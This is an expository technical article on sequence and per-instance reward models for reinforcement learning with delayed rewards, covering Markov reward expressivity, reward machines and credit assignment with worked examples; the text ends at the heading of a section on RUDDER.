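# Sequence models and per-instance reward models for tasks with delayed rewards

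## Delayed rewards and the two kinds of reward model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In many tasks the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. For example, a chess player gets a result only when the game ends, and a person rating a robot's work usually rates a whole stretch of it. Researchers often respond by training a second program, a reward model, which turns a limited number of overall ratings into a reward for every step. The two broad designs are the per-instance reward model, which scores each step by itself and adds up the scores, and the sequence reward model, which lets a step's score depend on the steps before it. Whether each design can represent a given task, and whether it can learn that task, depends on features of the task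 that are often grouped under the word "delayed".

### States, actions and returns

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each time step the robot is in a *state*, which in the simplest version is whether its battery is high or low. It then takes an *action*: search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or (when the battery is low) return to base and recharge. The reward is +1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs out and somebody has to rescue the robot. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The sequence of states and actions over one working day is a *trajectory*, and a single state with its action is an *instance*. The *return* is the total reward for the day. In a common variant, a discount factor makes later rewards count for less (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement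 Learning*).

A state has the *Markov property* if it contains everything about the past that affects what happens next, including rewards. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state and not on the process. A reward can therefore depend on history under one description of the state but not under another. Suppose cans count only if the robot has first fetched a fresh bin bag. A state that records only the battery level no longer determines what a can is worth, but a state that also includes one bit for "bag fetched" does. That bit is a *hidden state*, and adding it to the robot's observations is *state augmentation*. The literature calls a history-dependent reward like this one *non-Markovian*.

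### Why the labels cover whole trajectories

A reward for cans is easy to program, but nobody has a formula for a well-run business or a good backflip. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning a reward function from a user's feedback, then training an agent on it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The user only has to evaluate outcomes, not comment on every step. The learning algorithm handles *credit assignment*, which is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused the outcome. The paper explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

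Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, point out that in domains such as driving or healthcare, designing a reward for every possible pair of state and action is often impractical, whereas an evaluator can assess a period of behaviour. People also seem to give more useful answers about stretches of behaviour than about single states. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked contractors which of two video clips, each one to two seconds long, they preferred. Contractors compared clips nearly as fast as single states, and the clip comparisons helped the learner considerably more.

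### Scoring each step and adding

Take a trajectory $\xi$ with return label $G(\xi)$. A per-instance reward model passes each state and action through the same function, usually a neural network, and adds the outputs:

$$\hat G(\xi)=\sum_{t}\hat r(s_t,a_t).$$

Training compares the prediction with the label, typically through the squared error $(G-\hat G)^2$, and adjusts the function to shrink the error.

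A model can learn scores for individual steps from totals alone. Suppose the robot's battery stays high, a search always brings in two cans and a wait always one, but the manager reports only the day's total. On Monday the robot searches three times and waits once, for a total of 7. On Tuesday it searches once and waits three times, for a total of 5. The model starts with both scores at zero. Monday's error is 7, and gradient descent raises the score for searching three times as much as the score for waiting, because searching entered the sum three times. Tuesday's error changes the score for waiting more. Repeated passes over the two days settle on the only pair of scores that fits both totals, 2 for searching and 1 for waiting, although the manager never scored a step. This works because the two days mix searches and waits in different proportions. If every day had three searches and one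 wait, infinitely many pairs of scores would fit the total of 7.

With preferences in place of numbers the sum stays and only the comparison changes. Christiano and colleagues set the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 at

$$\hat P(1\succ 2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)},$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes. They note that without discounting the formula treats the person as indifferent to when things happen within the clip. They also note a way out of scoring each observation alone. For Atari games their model already took in the preceding four observations, and for tasks where the whole past matters they suggest a recurrent network.

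After training, the model gives the agent a reward at every step instead of one reward at the end. Researchers call this *reward redistribution* when the step rewards add up exactly or approximately to the original total.

### Carrying the past forward

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, keep the sum but let each term depend on a hidden state $h$:

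$$G(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t).$$

The function $\delta$ updates the hidden state $h$ at every step. In the bin-bag version of the can task, $h$ starts at 0, and $\delta$ sets it to 1 when the robot fetches the bag and keeps it at 1 afterwards. In practice, $h$ and $\delta$ are not given, so the reward function, the update rule and the starting value must be learned together from the same squared error on the return.

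A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is one way to build $\delta$. It is a recurrent neural network: it processes the steps in order and carries vectors of numbers from each step to the next. From the new input and its own previous output it computes three gates, each a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f$ scales the old memory $c$, the input gate $i$ scales newly proposed contents $\tilde c$, and the output gate $o$ controls how much of the result the rest of the network receives:

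$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde c_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t),$$

with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry. When the forget gate is close to 1 and the input gate close to 0, an entry passes through many steps almost unchanged. This is how a "bag fetched" entry can last from morning to evening.

An older design predicts the return from the LSTM's final vector only. Early and colleagues recover step rewards from it afterwards by taking the differences between successive partial predictions. In their own two designs, the network outputs a reward at each step and sums them to predict the return, so training acts directly on the rewards. One of the two also gives the scoring layer the current state and action directly, so the LSTM's vector need only hold information from the past.

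A transformer keeps a representation of every step instead of passing a vector from step to step. For each step, it computes a weighted average over the sequence. Each step produces a query, a key and a value vector. The dot product of one step's query with another step's key, divided by the square root of their dimension, gives a relevance score. A softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. In a *causal* transformer, the average covers only the current and earlier steps. When the robot picks up a can, the query at that step can match the key of the bag-fetching step directly, however many steps lie between, so the information doesn't have to survive a long chain of updates. Tang and colleagues build their reward model on a causal transformer, with a linear layer that converts each step's output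 into a reward. Early and colleagues prefer the LSTM for their purpose because, unlike a transformer, it contains an explicit counterpart to $h$.

### Trajectories as labelled bags

Learning step rewards from trajectory labels is a case of an older problem called multiple instance learning. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, in *Solving the Multiple-Instance Problem with Axis-Parallel Rectangles*, explain it with a locksmith who wants to know what shape of key opens a supply room. Each staff member hands him a key chain, and he learns only that some key on it works. Their application was drug design, where a molecule can fold into many shapes and perhaps only one binds to the target.

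In the later vocabulary of multiple-instance learning, the chain is a *bag*, the keys are *instances*, and only bags have labels. Early and colleagues treat a trajectory as a bag labelled with its return, and its steps as instances whose labels are the unobserved rewards. The per-instance reward model corresponds to a method already known in multiple-instance learning, in which a network scores instances independently and pools the scores.

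The correspondence is structural, but delayed-reward tasks differ from the locksmith's case in two ways. Steps come in order, whereas keys on a ring do not. The classic rule for combining instances is also a maximum rather than a sum. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) state that a bag is positive if at least one instance in it falls within the concept, and negative otherwise. With instance labels of 0 and 1, the bag's label is the largest instance label, so a second working key does not make a chain more positive. How instance labels combine, the *aggregation rule*, is therefore a separate assumption, and anyone who fits a reward model by adding scores assumes that the rule is a sum.

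### Delay, history and totals that are not sums

The can robot can have three quite different kinds of trouble.

The reward may come late. Suppose the manager counts the cans in the evening, subtracts three for each rescue and reports one number. Each can still adds one and each rescue still subtracts three, but the total doesn't show which of the robot's decisions earned it. According to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), a late reward is a weak, high-variance signal for early decisions. In *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026), for example, a language model predicts the path of a moving object by writing out coordinates token by token. Every intermediate reward is zero and the score arrives after the last token, so every token receives the same final return, whether it helped or hurt. But the past is fully available, because the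 state at each step includes all the earlier tokens.

The battery level at closing time doesn't determine the manager's evening number, so strictly speaking the *observed* reward is history-dependent. The choice of reward model, however, depends on the step rewards behind that number. If the current state and action determine each step reward, and the evening number is the sum of those rewards, a per-instance model has the right form and the remaining problem is credit assignment.

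The bin-bag rule causes a different problem, which would remain even if the manager paid for each can on the spot. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives a typical example, in which an agent must complete a set of sub-tasks in an office in a fixed order. Two test tasks from Early and colleagues isolate the effect further. In both, an agent moves around a plane, and its state is only its position. In *Timer*, the agent loses one point for each step inside a treasure zone up to step 50 and gains one point for each step there afterwards. In *Key*, the treasure is worth nothing until the agent has collected a key by passing through another zone. The same position therefore has different values at different times, which a score computed from position alone can't capture.

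History dependence can be inconvenient to remove by hand. Murphy gives the example of Minecraft, where a single frame may not show whether the agent has sheared a sheep for its wool. One published reward model for the game uses the last several frames. When the relevant events can be named, researchers can use a *reward machine*, a small automaton that changes state on events such as "reached the marketplace" and outputs rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the machine keeps just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again. The paper's mining task has delayed rewards as well as history dependence, since two relevant events bring no reward and the agent receives 1 only when it reaches the marketplace. *DeepDFA* (2026) distinguishes non-Markovian tasks by whether history affects the rewards, the transitions between environment states, or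 both. The formula of Early and colleagues covers only rewards, and its hidden state tracks events without influencing them.

Finally, the total may not be a sum. The manager might, for example, rate the day by its best hour. Each hour's value would still depend on that hour alone, so no step reward would depend on history, but adding the hours would give the wrong answer. Earlier work on delayed rewards usually assumed both that each step's reward depends only on the current state and action and that the total adds these rewards with equal weight. Tang and colleagues separate the two assumptions. They doubt the equal weights because people who look back on an experience tend to give its most striking moments extra importance. Their model outputs a weighted sum, and the weight on a step can depend on the whole sequence, including later steps.

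A sequence model can convert this last difficulty into history dependence. If the hourly counts are 2, 5 and 3, the hidden state can hold the best count so far, and the model can reward each hour only for the improvement. The rewards are then 2, 3 and 0, which add up to the maximum, 5. The same method works for any total, given enough memory, because the differences between successive partial totals always sum to the final one. An additive sequence model can therefore handle non-additive tasks, but it has to learn what to track in its hidden state, and the reward it assigns to the third hour no longer describes that hour's own quality.

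### Memory in the reward model and memory in the policy

A reward model with memory can score the Key task correctly and still leave the agent unable to solve it. Midway between the key and the treasure, the agent should head for the treasure if it has the key and for the key if it doesn't. A policy whose only input is the current position must respond the same way in both cases, however accurate the rewards. Conversely, a policy with an excellent memory, trained on a per-instance reward model, will optimise rewards that don't account for the key.

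Murphy lists the usual ways to give a policy memory. *Frame stacking* gives the policy the last few observations, which is simple but loses anything older. A recurrent policy summarises the past in its own network state. Early and colleagues instead use the reward model's memory. At each step their LSTM supplies the reward, and they append its hidden state to the agent's observation, so that an ordinary learning algorithm can treat the task as Markovian. When an agent fails on a history-dependent task, the reward model may therefore not be at fault, and an experiment that gives memory to both the reward model and the policy can't show which of them needed it.

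## What a sum of independent scores can and cannot represent

### When delay is the only difficulty

A model that scores steps one at a time can still work when the reward comes late. Suppose a task has three kinds of step, A, B and C, and an evaluator reports only the total for each trajectory. A trajectory made of A and B earns 3, one made of B and C earns 5, and one made of A and C earns 4. Together the three totals count every step twice, so A + B + C is half of 12, which is 6. Subtracting each total from 6 gives the score of the missing step, so the totals determine every score: C = 3, A = 1 and B = 2.

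The general rule comes from counting. Let $n_x(\xi)$ be the number of times a step of type $x$ occurs in trajectory $\xi$. A per-instance model predicts

$$\hat G(\xi)=\sum_x n_x(\xi)\,\hat r(x),$$

so each labelled trajectory supplies one linear equation in the unknown scores. Put the counts in a table with one row per trajectory and one column per step type. If the return really is a sum of step rewards, the totals determine those rewards exactly when the rank of the table equals the number of step types. Otherwise some change to the scores leaves every total as it was. Without the third trajectory, for example, A could be any number, with B = 3 − A and C = 2 + A, and a thousand more copies of the first two trajectories wouldn't help.

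Sometimes the structure of the task prevents the data from determining a unique set of scores. Suppose every trajectory has one opening step (A or B) and one closing step (C or D). Raising both opening scores by 10 and lowering both closing scores by 10 changes no total, so even data on all four combinations can't determine the individual scores. This doesn't affect predictions as long as every future trajectory also has one opening and one closing step. But the prediction for a trajectory with two opening steps and no closing step can be off by 20. More generally, the data determine the prediction for a new trajectory when its row of counts is a linear combination of the rows in the table.

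Preferences between clips constrain the per-step scores less than totals do. The formula that Christiano and colleagues use to predict preferences depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed scores, so if all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step's score changes no predicted preference. The constant can still change an agent's behavior if its episodes vary in length, because a positive constant encourages it to prolong an episode and a negative one encourages it to finish early.

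Noisy labels make the scores less precise but don't change any of this. In the first example, A is half of AB + AC − BC. If each total has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate of A has variance $\tfrac34\sigma^2$, and averaging repeated labels reduces this variance.

### The same steps in a different order

Now let the return depend on order. Take a trajectory with steps $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and a second trajectory with the same steps in the order $x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(T)}$, where $\sigma$ is any permutation. A per-instance model predicts for the second one

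$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r(x_{\sigma(t)})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r(x_t),$$

because both sums contain the same terms. The two predictions are therefore equal. The argument doesn't mention the size of the network, the amount of data or the training method, so improving any of them can't help.

Suppose that "key then treasure" has return 1, "treasure then key" has return 0, and both are equally common. The model has to give both the same prediction $p$, and its mean squared error is

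$$\tfrac12(1-p)^2+\tfrac12p^2 .$$

The minimum is at $p=0.5$, where the error is 0.25. If a fraction $q$ of the trajectories have the key first, the best prediction is $q$ and the smallest possible error is $q(1-q)$.

The same reasoning gives a floor for any task. Group together all trajectories with the same step counts $N$. The model makes one prediction per group, and the best single prediction for a group is its mean return, which leaves the variance within the group as error. Over all groups,

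$$\mathbb E\big[(G-\hat G)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(G\mid N)\big]+\mathbb E\big[(\mathbb E[G\mid N]-\hat G)^2\big].$$

The first term is the average variance of the return among trajectories with the same steps, and no per-instance model can have an error below it. The second term is the error in predicting the mean return of each such group. It can also stay above zero, because these means need not be sums of step scores.

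Both terms appear if the data also include trajectories with only the key and only the treasure, each with return 0. If all four kinds are equally common, the best scores are 0.2 for the key and 0.2 for the treasure, and the mean squared error is 0.15. Of this, 0.125 comes from predicting the same return for both orders. The remaining 0.025 arises because no pair of scores can fit the mean returns of 0 for the key alone, 0 for the treasure alone and 0.5 for both. Since the scores add up to 0.4 for collecting both items in either order, an agent trained on them may well go to the treasure first if it is nearer, and earn nothing.

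A small error doesn't rule this out. If 95% of the recorded trajectories with both items have the key first, the floor is only 0.0475, and a model can reach it while also predicting 0.95 for the wrong order. In continuous environments, where exact reorderings are rare, a per-instance network can also predict returns better than the rule itself would allow. For example, in the Key task of Early and colleagues, an agent moves in different directions on the way from key to treasure and on the way back. The network could use those movements as a stand-in for the key until an agent takes an unfamiliar route.

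The proof depends on equal weights. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second step counts for less, and a model can fit the two original labels exactly by giving the key a score of about 5.26 and the treasure about −4.74. This works only because there are just two labels to fit, and an agent trained on these scores would take the key and avoid the treasure. If the key alone and the treasure alone are also labeled with return 0, an exact fit requires both scores to be 0, which makes the prediction for "key then treasure" 0 as well.

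### A maximum fails without any help from order

The second term of the error can be positive even when the order of steps doesn't matter. Suppose each step is of type 0 or 1, and the return is the highest type in the trajectory. The sequences 00, 01 and 11 then have returns 0, 1 and 1. If $a$ and $b$ are the scores for the two types, the predictions are $2a$, $a+b$ and $2b$. The middle prediction is always halfway between the other two, so a model that gets 00 and 11 right must predict 0.5 for 01 instead of 1.

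The least-squares compromise minimises

$$(2a)^2+(a+b-1)^2+(2b-1)^2 .$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $5a+b=1$ and $a+5b=3$, so $a=\tfrac1{12}$ and $b=\tfrac7{12}$. The predictions are $\tfrac16$, $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac76$, and the mean squared error is $\tfrac1{18}$. Trajectories with the same steps always have the same return here, so the whole error comes from restricting the predictions to sums of independent step scores.

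Independent scores can model this task exactly if each score is 0 or 1 and the model takes their maximum instead of their sum. A poor fit to trajectory labels therefore doesn't show by itself that a reward depends on history, and a researcher who responds by adding memory may be changing the wrong assumption.

### Ranking behaviour and reproducing labels

An agent that maximises reward can pick the best sequence without the evaluator's exact numbers if its scores rank the sequences correctly. If the sequences 00, 01 and 11 have returns 0, 1 and 4, scoring each step as 0 or 1 predicts returns of 0, 1 and 2. The last prediction is wrong, but the agent still picks 11. A correct ranking may not be enough when outcomes are random. A policy that produces 00 or 11 with equal chance has an average return of 2, so it should beat a policy that always produces 01, but the additive scores give both policies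 an average of 1.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies this weaker requirement. A *Markov reward*, as the paper defines it, depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state. In the paper's setup, a designer must use such a reward to convey a task to a learning agent. The environment is finite, and the designer cannot change it, its states or the discount factor. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of a given length. A reward expresses the task if the resulting values or returns put the policies or trajectories in the required order, and it need not reproduce any particular label.

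Even so, they prove that each of the three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Let $x_1,x_2$ be the rewards of the two actions in the first state and $y_1,y_2$ those in the second, with any discount already included. The good trajectories have returns $x_1+y_2$ and $x_2+y_1$, and the bad ones have $x_1+y_1$ and $x_2+y_2$. Each pair adds up to $x_1+x_2+y_1+y_2$, so the two good returns can't both exceed both bad ones. Unlike the reordering proof, this argument works for trajectories that contain different steps. It shows that a sum can't make the value of one step depend on what another step was.

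Like the return of a trajectory, the value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards. The reward for each state and action is multiplied by how often, after discounting, the policy is expected to visit it. Two policies with the same expected discounted visits therefore have the same value under every Markov reward. This explains another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which Alice accepts one policy and rejects a second that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. They also use this sum to test whether a Markov reward can meet Alice's requirements. They compute the visits for the relevant policies, write her requirements as linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, and solve a linear program, which in polynomial time either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

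Whether a Markov reward can express a task can depend on whether Alice requires the acceptable policies to be equally good. In one example, every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. No Markov reward can make the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse, for the same reason that no additive scores fit the maximum of two binary steps. If Alice lets the acceptable policies differ in value, a lower reward for the second action in each state is enough. A per-instance model can therefore work for a "best step" task when the agent only has to avoid failure, although it will prefer two successes to one when the task gives no reason to.

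The failures also occur outside contrived examples. The researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, in environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. A reward model that ranks policies correctly where it was trained may therefore rank them wrongly elsewhere, even if the task hasn't changed.

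### Which goals fit a Markov reward

Abel and colleagues show that a sum of scores cannot represent some tasks, and they show how to detect those tasks. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which such a sum can represent a task. It starts from preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If the preferences satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), there is a utility $u$ whose expected value reproduces them.

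With these four axioms alone, some reward always exists. For a history $h$ and a next step $t$, define

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h).$$

The rewards along a history add up to its utility, apart from the constant utility of the empty history. Each reward is a difference of partial totals, as it was when the can robot received rewards for its best hour. However, $r$ depends on the whole history, and computing it generally requires a complete memory.

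A fifth axiom removes that dependence. In terms of utilities, it states that putting a step $t$ in front of two histories $A$ and $B$ multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1:

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big).$$

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$, both depending only on the step, satisfy $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$. The per-instance sum is the special case in which $\gamma$ is 1 for every step, so an earlier step can't change how much better one continuation is than another.

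The key task breaks the fifth axiom for every discount. Without a key, taking the treasure and waiting are both worth 0. If the agent picks up a key first, taking the treasure is worth 1 and waiting is still worth 0. The difference between them goes from 0 to 1, which is impossible if picking up the key only multiplies that difference by a discount.

A discount that varies from step to step can sometimes make the total reward equal the maximum step value. Suppose steps are worth 0 or 1, where a step worth 1 has reward 1 and discount 0, and a step worth 0 has reward 0 and discount 1. The first success then earns 1 and cancels everything after it, so the total equals the maximum. This fails with three levels, 0, 1 and 2. If a step worth 1 comes before histories worth 0, 1 and 2, the maxima are 1, 1 and 2. Matching the first two requires a discount of 0, and matching the last two requires a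 discount of 1. In this theorem, a Markov reward can therefore express slightly more than a sum of per-instance scores can, so results about one don't automatically apply to the other.

Using several reward numbers at once also widens the range of goals that rewards can represent. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a multidimensional Markov reward that characterises it. Bowling and colleagues point out that the extra range comes from violating at least one of their axioms, so maximising a single expected sum no longer describes the goal.

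### Clocks, windows and hidden states

One remedy is to include more information in each step. The simplest addition is the current time. In the Timer task, where the treasure changes value after step 50, position and time together determine the reward. Adding the time also works for Moving, a variant by Early and colleagues in which the treasure zone slides left and right at constant speed. However, each position can now appear at up to 100 different times. A model that learns each combination of position and time separately needs data for each one, although in Timer a single bit indicating whether step 50 has passed would be enough.

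Adding a clock lets an additive model distinguish the two orders, because "treasure at step 2" is now a different step from "treasure at step 1", but the model still cannot represent the key task. There are four trajectories in which the agent first takes the key or waits, and then takes the treasure or waits. Key–treasure and wait–wait together contain the same time-stamped steps as key–wait and wait–treasure, so an additive model must give both pairs the same combined total. The true totals are 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

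A window of recent steps, like the four observations that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari, includes some history and fits some rewards exactly. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it within the previous $k$ steps. Scoring each step together with the $k$ before it covers this rule completely. However, the number of possible inputs grows quickly with the length of the window. With ten kinds of step, a four-step window has 10,000 possible inputs. The window also leaves out anything older. If the agent picked up the key thirty steps ago, a four-step window at the treasure looks the same as it would without the key, and the error floor returns among trajectories whose windows match.

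A hidden state stores only the parts of the history that affect rewards. Bacchus and colleagues let a designer attach rewards to formulas in a logic about the past, with operators such as "previously", "once" and "since". Their algorithm works backwards from each formula that affects a reward to find what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now. It then labels each state with enough of these facts to determine both the current reward and the next label.

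Suppose the reward requires Q to be true now and P to have been true two steps ago. If P and Q are the only facts about the world, there are four ordinary states. When Q is false, the reward is zero whatever happened earlier, so the label only has to record whether P held one step ago, because the next reward may depend on it. When Q is true, the label must also record whether P held two steps ago. The two states where Q is false therefore need two labels each, and the two where Q is true need four each, giving 12 expanded states. Rewards depend only on the expanded state, and Bacchus and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the expanded problem gives an optimal policy for the original.

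The expansion can be small or very large. Tracking whether G has ever happened takes one bit, although the number of histories that bit summarizes grows without limit. A reward for what was true exactly $n$ steps ago can need $2^n$ labels per state, or 1,024 for $n=10$, because each of the last $n$ steps will later determine a reward. Bacchus and colleagues regard this growth as inherent in the reward, and conclude that their method works poorly when a lot of history is relevant.

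### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, store the hidden state in a reward machine, which they define by a finite set of states, a starting state, rules for changing state when certain events occur, and a reward for each transition. (In the fuller version, each machine state supplies a whole reward function.) A separate labelling function detects the events in the environment. The key task needs three machine states:

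| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key | key | has key | 0 |
| no key | treasure | no key | 0 |
| has key | key | has key | 0 |
| has key | treasure | finished | 1 |

On "key then treasure", the machine moves from "no key" to "has key" and then to "finished", with rewards 0 and 1. On "treasure then key", it stays in "no key" and then moves to "has key", with both rewards 0. If we write each expanded step as a pair of environment state and machine state before the step, the first trajectory is (key, no key), (treasure, has key) and the second is (treasure, no key), (key, no key). These are no longer reorderings of the same steps, so the equality proof doesn't apply, and a per-instance model over the pairs can fit both labels exactly.

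In the office task of Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. Their reward machine stays in one state until the robot gets the coffee, then in another until the robot reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode without reward. A one-state machine can represent any Markov reward. With more states, a machine can distinguish any histories that a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish, which covers sequences, loops and conditions.

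A finite machine cannot count without limit. Suppose the agent earns a reward whenever it has opened exactly as many chests as it has found keys. The machine would need a separate state for every possible difference between the two counts, and the difference has no limit. For any fixed bound $N$, a finite machine can do the job, as *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) notes for its own counting task, but a large range can require very many states. That paper instead adds memory and variables to the machine. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, which suits tasks with nested parts, such as closing doors in the reverse order of opening them. It also describes an earlier design with counters. Two counters are enough to give that design the power of a general computer, but learning with it can require significant computation.

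Noisy rewards pose a different problem for an ordinary reward machine, which outputs exact numbers. If the same ore fetches 0.95 one day and 1.02 the next, a learning algorithm finds either no consistent machine or a huge one that fits the noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, a longer version of work first published in 2022, replaces each number with a probability distribution. The algorithm keeps its current machine as long as every observed reward lies within a known distance of the machine's expected reward, and otherwise corrects or relearns it. For choosing a policy, the machine only has to get the expected rewards right. The user has to know a bound on the noise in advance, and the noise in one reward must not hide another reward. For example, rewards spread evenly over 0 to 1 can hide others spread over 0.1 to 0.2, although the averages differ.

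All these machines also need someone to supply the events. In *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024), the agent sees only images of a grid containing a pickaxe, lava and a door, and must visit all three in any order. Each image shows where the agent is but not where it has been. A neural network assigns a probability to each possible event, and the automaton carries probabilities over its states instead of a single state. In the key task, if the network assigns a 90% probability to the agent having just touched the key, the machine moves from 100% "no key" to 10% "no key" and 90% "has key". If the agent then reaches the treasure with certainty, the expected reward is 0.9. Every operation is differentiable, so errors in predicted reward can train the network.

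Several solutions can fit the training data equally well, just as the scores of the opening and closing steps could trade off. Because the three visits may come in any order, a network that swaps the labels "lava" and "door" still predicts every reward correctly. Umili and colleagues call such cases unremovable reasoning shortcuts, because they come from the task's structure and more data cannot remove them. The mistake is harmless for this reward but would matter if a second task used the same detector to avoid lava. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, drop the predefined events and learn from data which transitions should change the machine's state.

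### Whether a rich enough state settles the matter

Per-instance models fail in all these cases because the state leaves something out. Adding a key bit, a clock or a running maximum makes the reward depend only on the current step again, and in many of these tasks the addition is small. For the two-action task, Bowling and colleagues report that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolved the counterexample with a simple procedure for constructing states.

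It also extends to totals that aren't sums. Suppose the manager of the can robot counts the day's last hour twice, and the robot doesn't know which hour will be the last. With hourly counts of 2, 5 and 3, the total is 2 + 5 + 6 = 13. If the day had ended after one hour, the total would have been 4, and after two hours it would have been 12. Rewarding the robot with the change in this total each hour gives 4, 8 and 1, which add up to 13. Each reward is double the current hour's count, minus the previous hour's count, so the state needs only one extra number, the previous hour's count.

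The reply works for every return function if the state is the entire history, but this makes the learning problem from the start of the section much worse. With two kinds of step and trajectories of length two, there are four possible trajectories and so at most four totals. Six histories need scores, two of length one and four of length two, so even complete data can't determine the scores. Each new trajectory also ends in a history that has never occurred before, and a model that treats histories as unrelated learns nothing about it from the others. Abel and colleagues restrict themselves to Markov rewards for a similar reason: the number of possible histories grows very quickly with length, and it isn't clear that rewards defined on them are reasonable to learn.

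A useful state must therefore be small enough for the same values to recur across many trajectories, yet keep every distinction that affects the reward. When a designer knows what matters and can detect it, they can add it to the state, and a per-instance model is then enough. The agent's policy must receive the same added information. When nobody knows what matters, a learning algorithm has to extract this information from earlier steps, and some architectures do this better than others. The final layer may still score one step at a time, using the extracted information, as in the LSTM models of Early and colleagues. But a treasure's score now depends on whether the agent picked up a key earlier, so the whole system is a sequence reward model.

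## Experiments where the delayed reward is a sum of step rewards

When the return is a sum and each step's reward depends only on that step, a per-instance reward model has the right form. An agent that learns directly from the delayed total can still need very many episodes, so researchers first try to split the total into step rewards. Some use a sequence model to do this and others don't, so these tasks can show whether memory helps when the rewards don't require it.

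### Why delay alone slows learning

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. It is the sum of the expected immediate reward and the expected future reward. When rewards are delayed, nearly all of it is future reward.

*Temporal-difference learning* estimates the future part from the current estimate for the next step. Suppose an agent always goes through the same ten steps and receives a reward of 1 after the last one. All estimates start at 0, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards its target. In the first episode only the last step's estimate changes, to 0.1, because the targets for the other nine steps are based on estimates that are still 0. In the second episode the ninth step's estimate rises to 0.01. After ten episodes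 the first step's estimate is $0.1^{10}$, and it takes nearly 100 episodes to reach 0.5. The systematic error that comes from using inaccurate estimates as targets is the method's *bias*.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) state in *RUDDER*, with a proof in the appendix, that the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the length of the delay. In the ten-step example, the growth depends on the size of the updates. With a fixed step size of 0.1, each extra step of delay adds about ten episodes. If each estimate is instead the average of all its past targets, a natural choice when rewards are noisy, the estimate for the first step needs about 9,000 episodes to reach 0.5, and each extra step of delay multiplies that number by about 2.7.

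*Monte Carlo learning* avoids this bias by using the return that followed an action, but that return also includes everything else that happened later. Suppose one opening action is worth 1 more than the other, and 100 unrelated events afterwards each add or subtract 1 at random. The return has a standard deviation of 10, so the agent must try each action 800 times before the standard error of the difference between their average returns falls to 0.5. If the agent saw each action's own contribution immediately, one trial of each would be enough. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that the number of states whose estimates a delayed reward affects can grow exponentially with the delay. For example, if every state has two possible predecessors, there can be 1,024 states ten steps before the reward.

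Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, varied the delay while keeping the underlying rewards fixed. They trained soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on two robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The agent received nothing for $k-1$ steps and then the accumulated reward at step $k$. It performed worse as the delay increased.

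### How RUDDER redistributes a return

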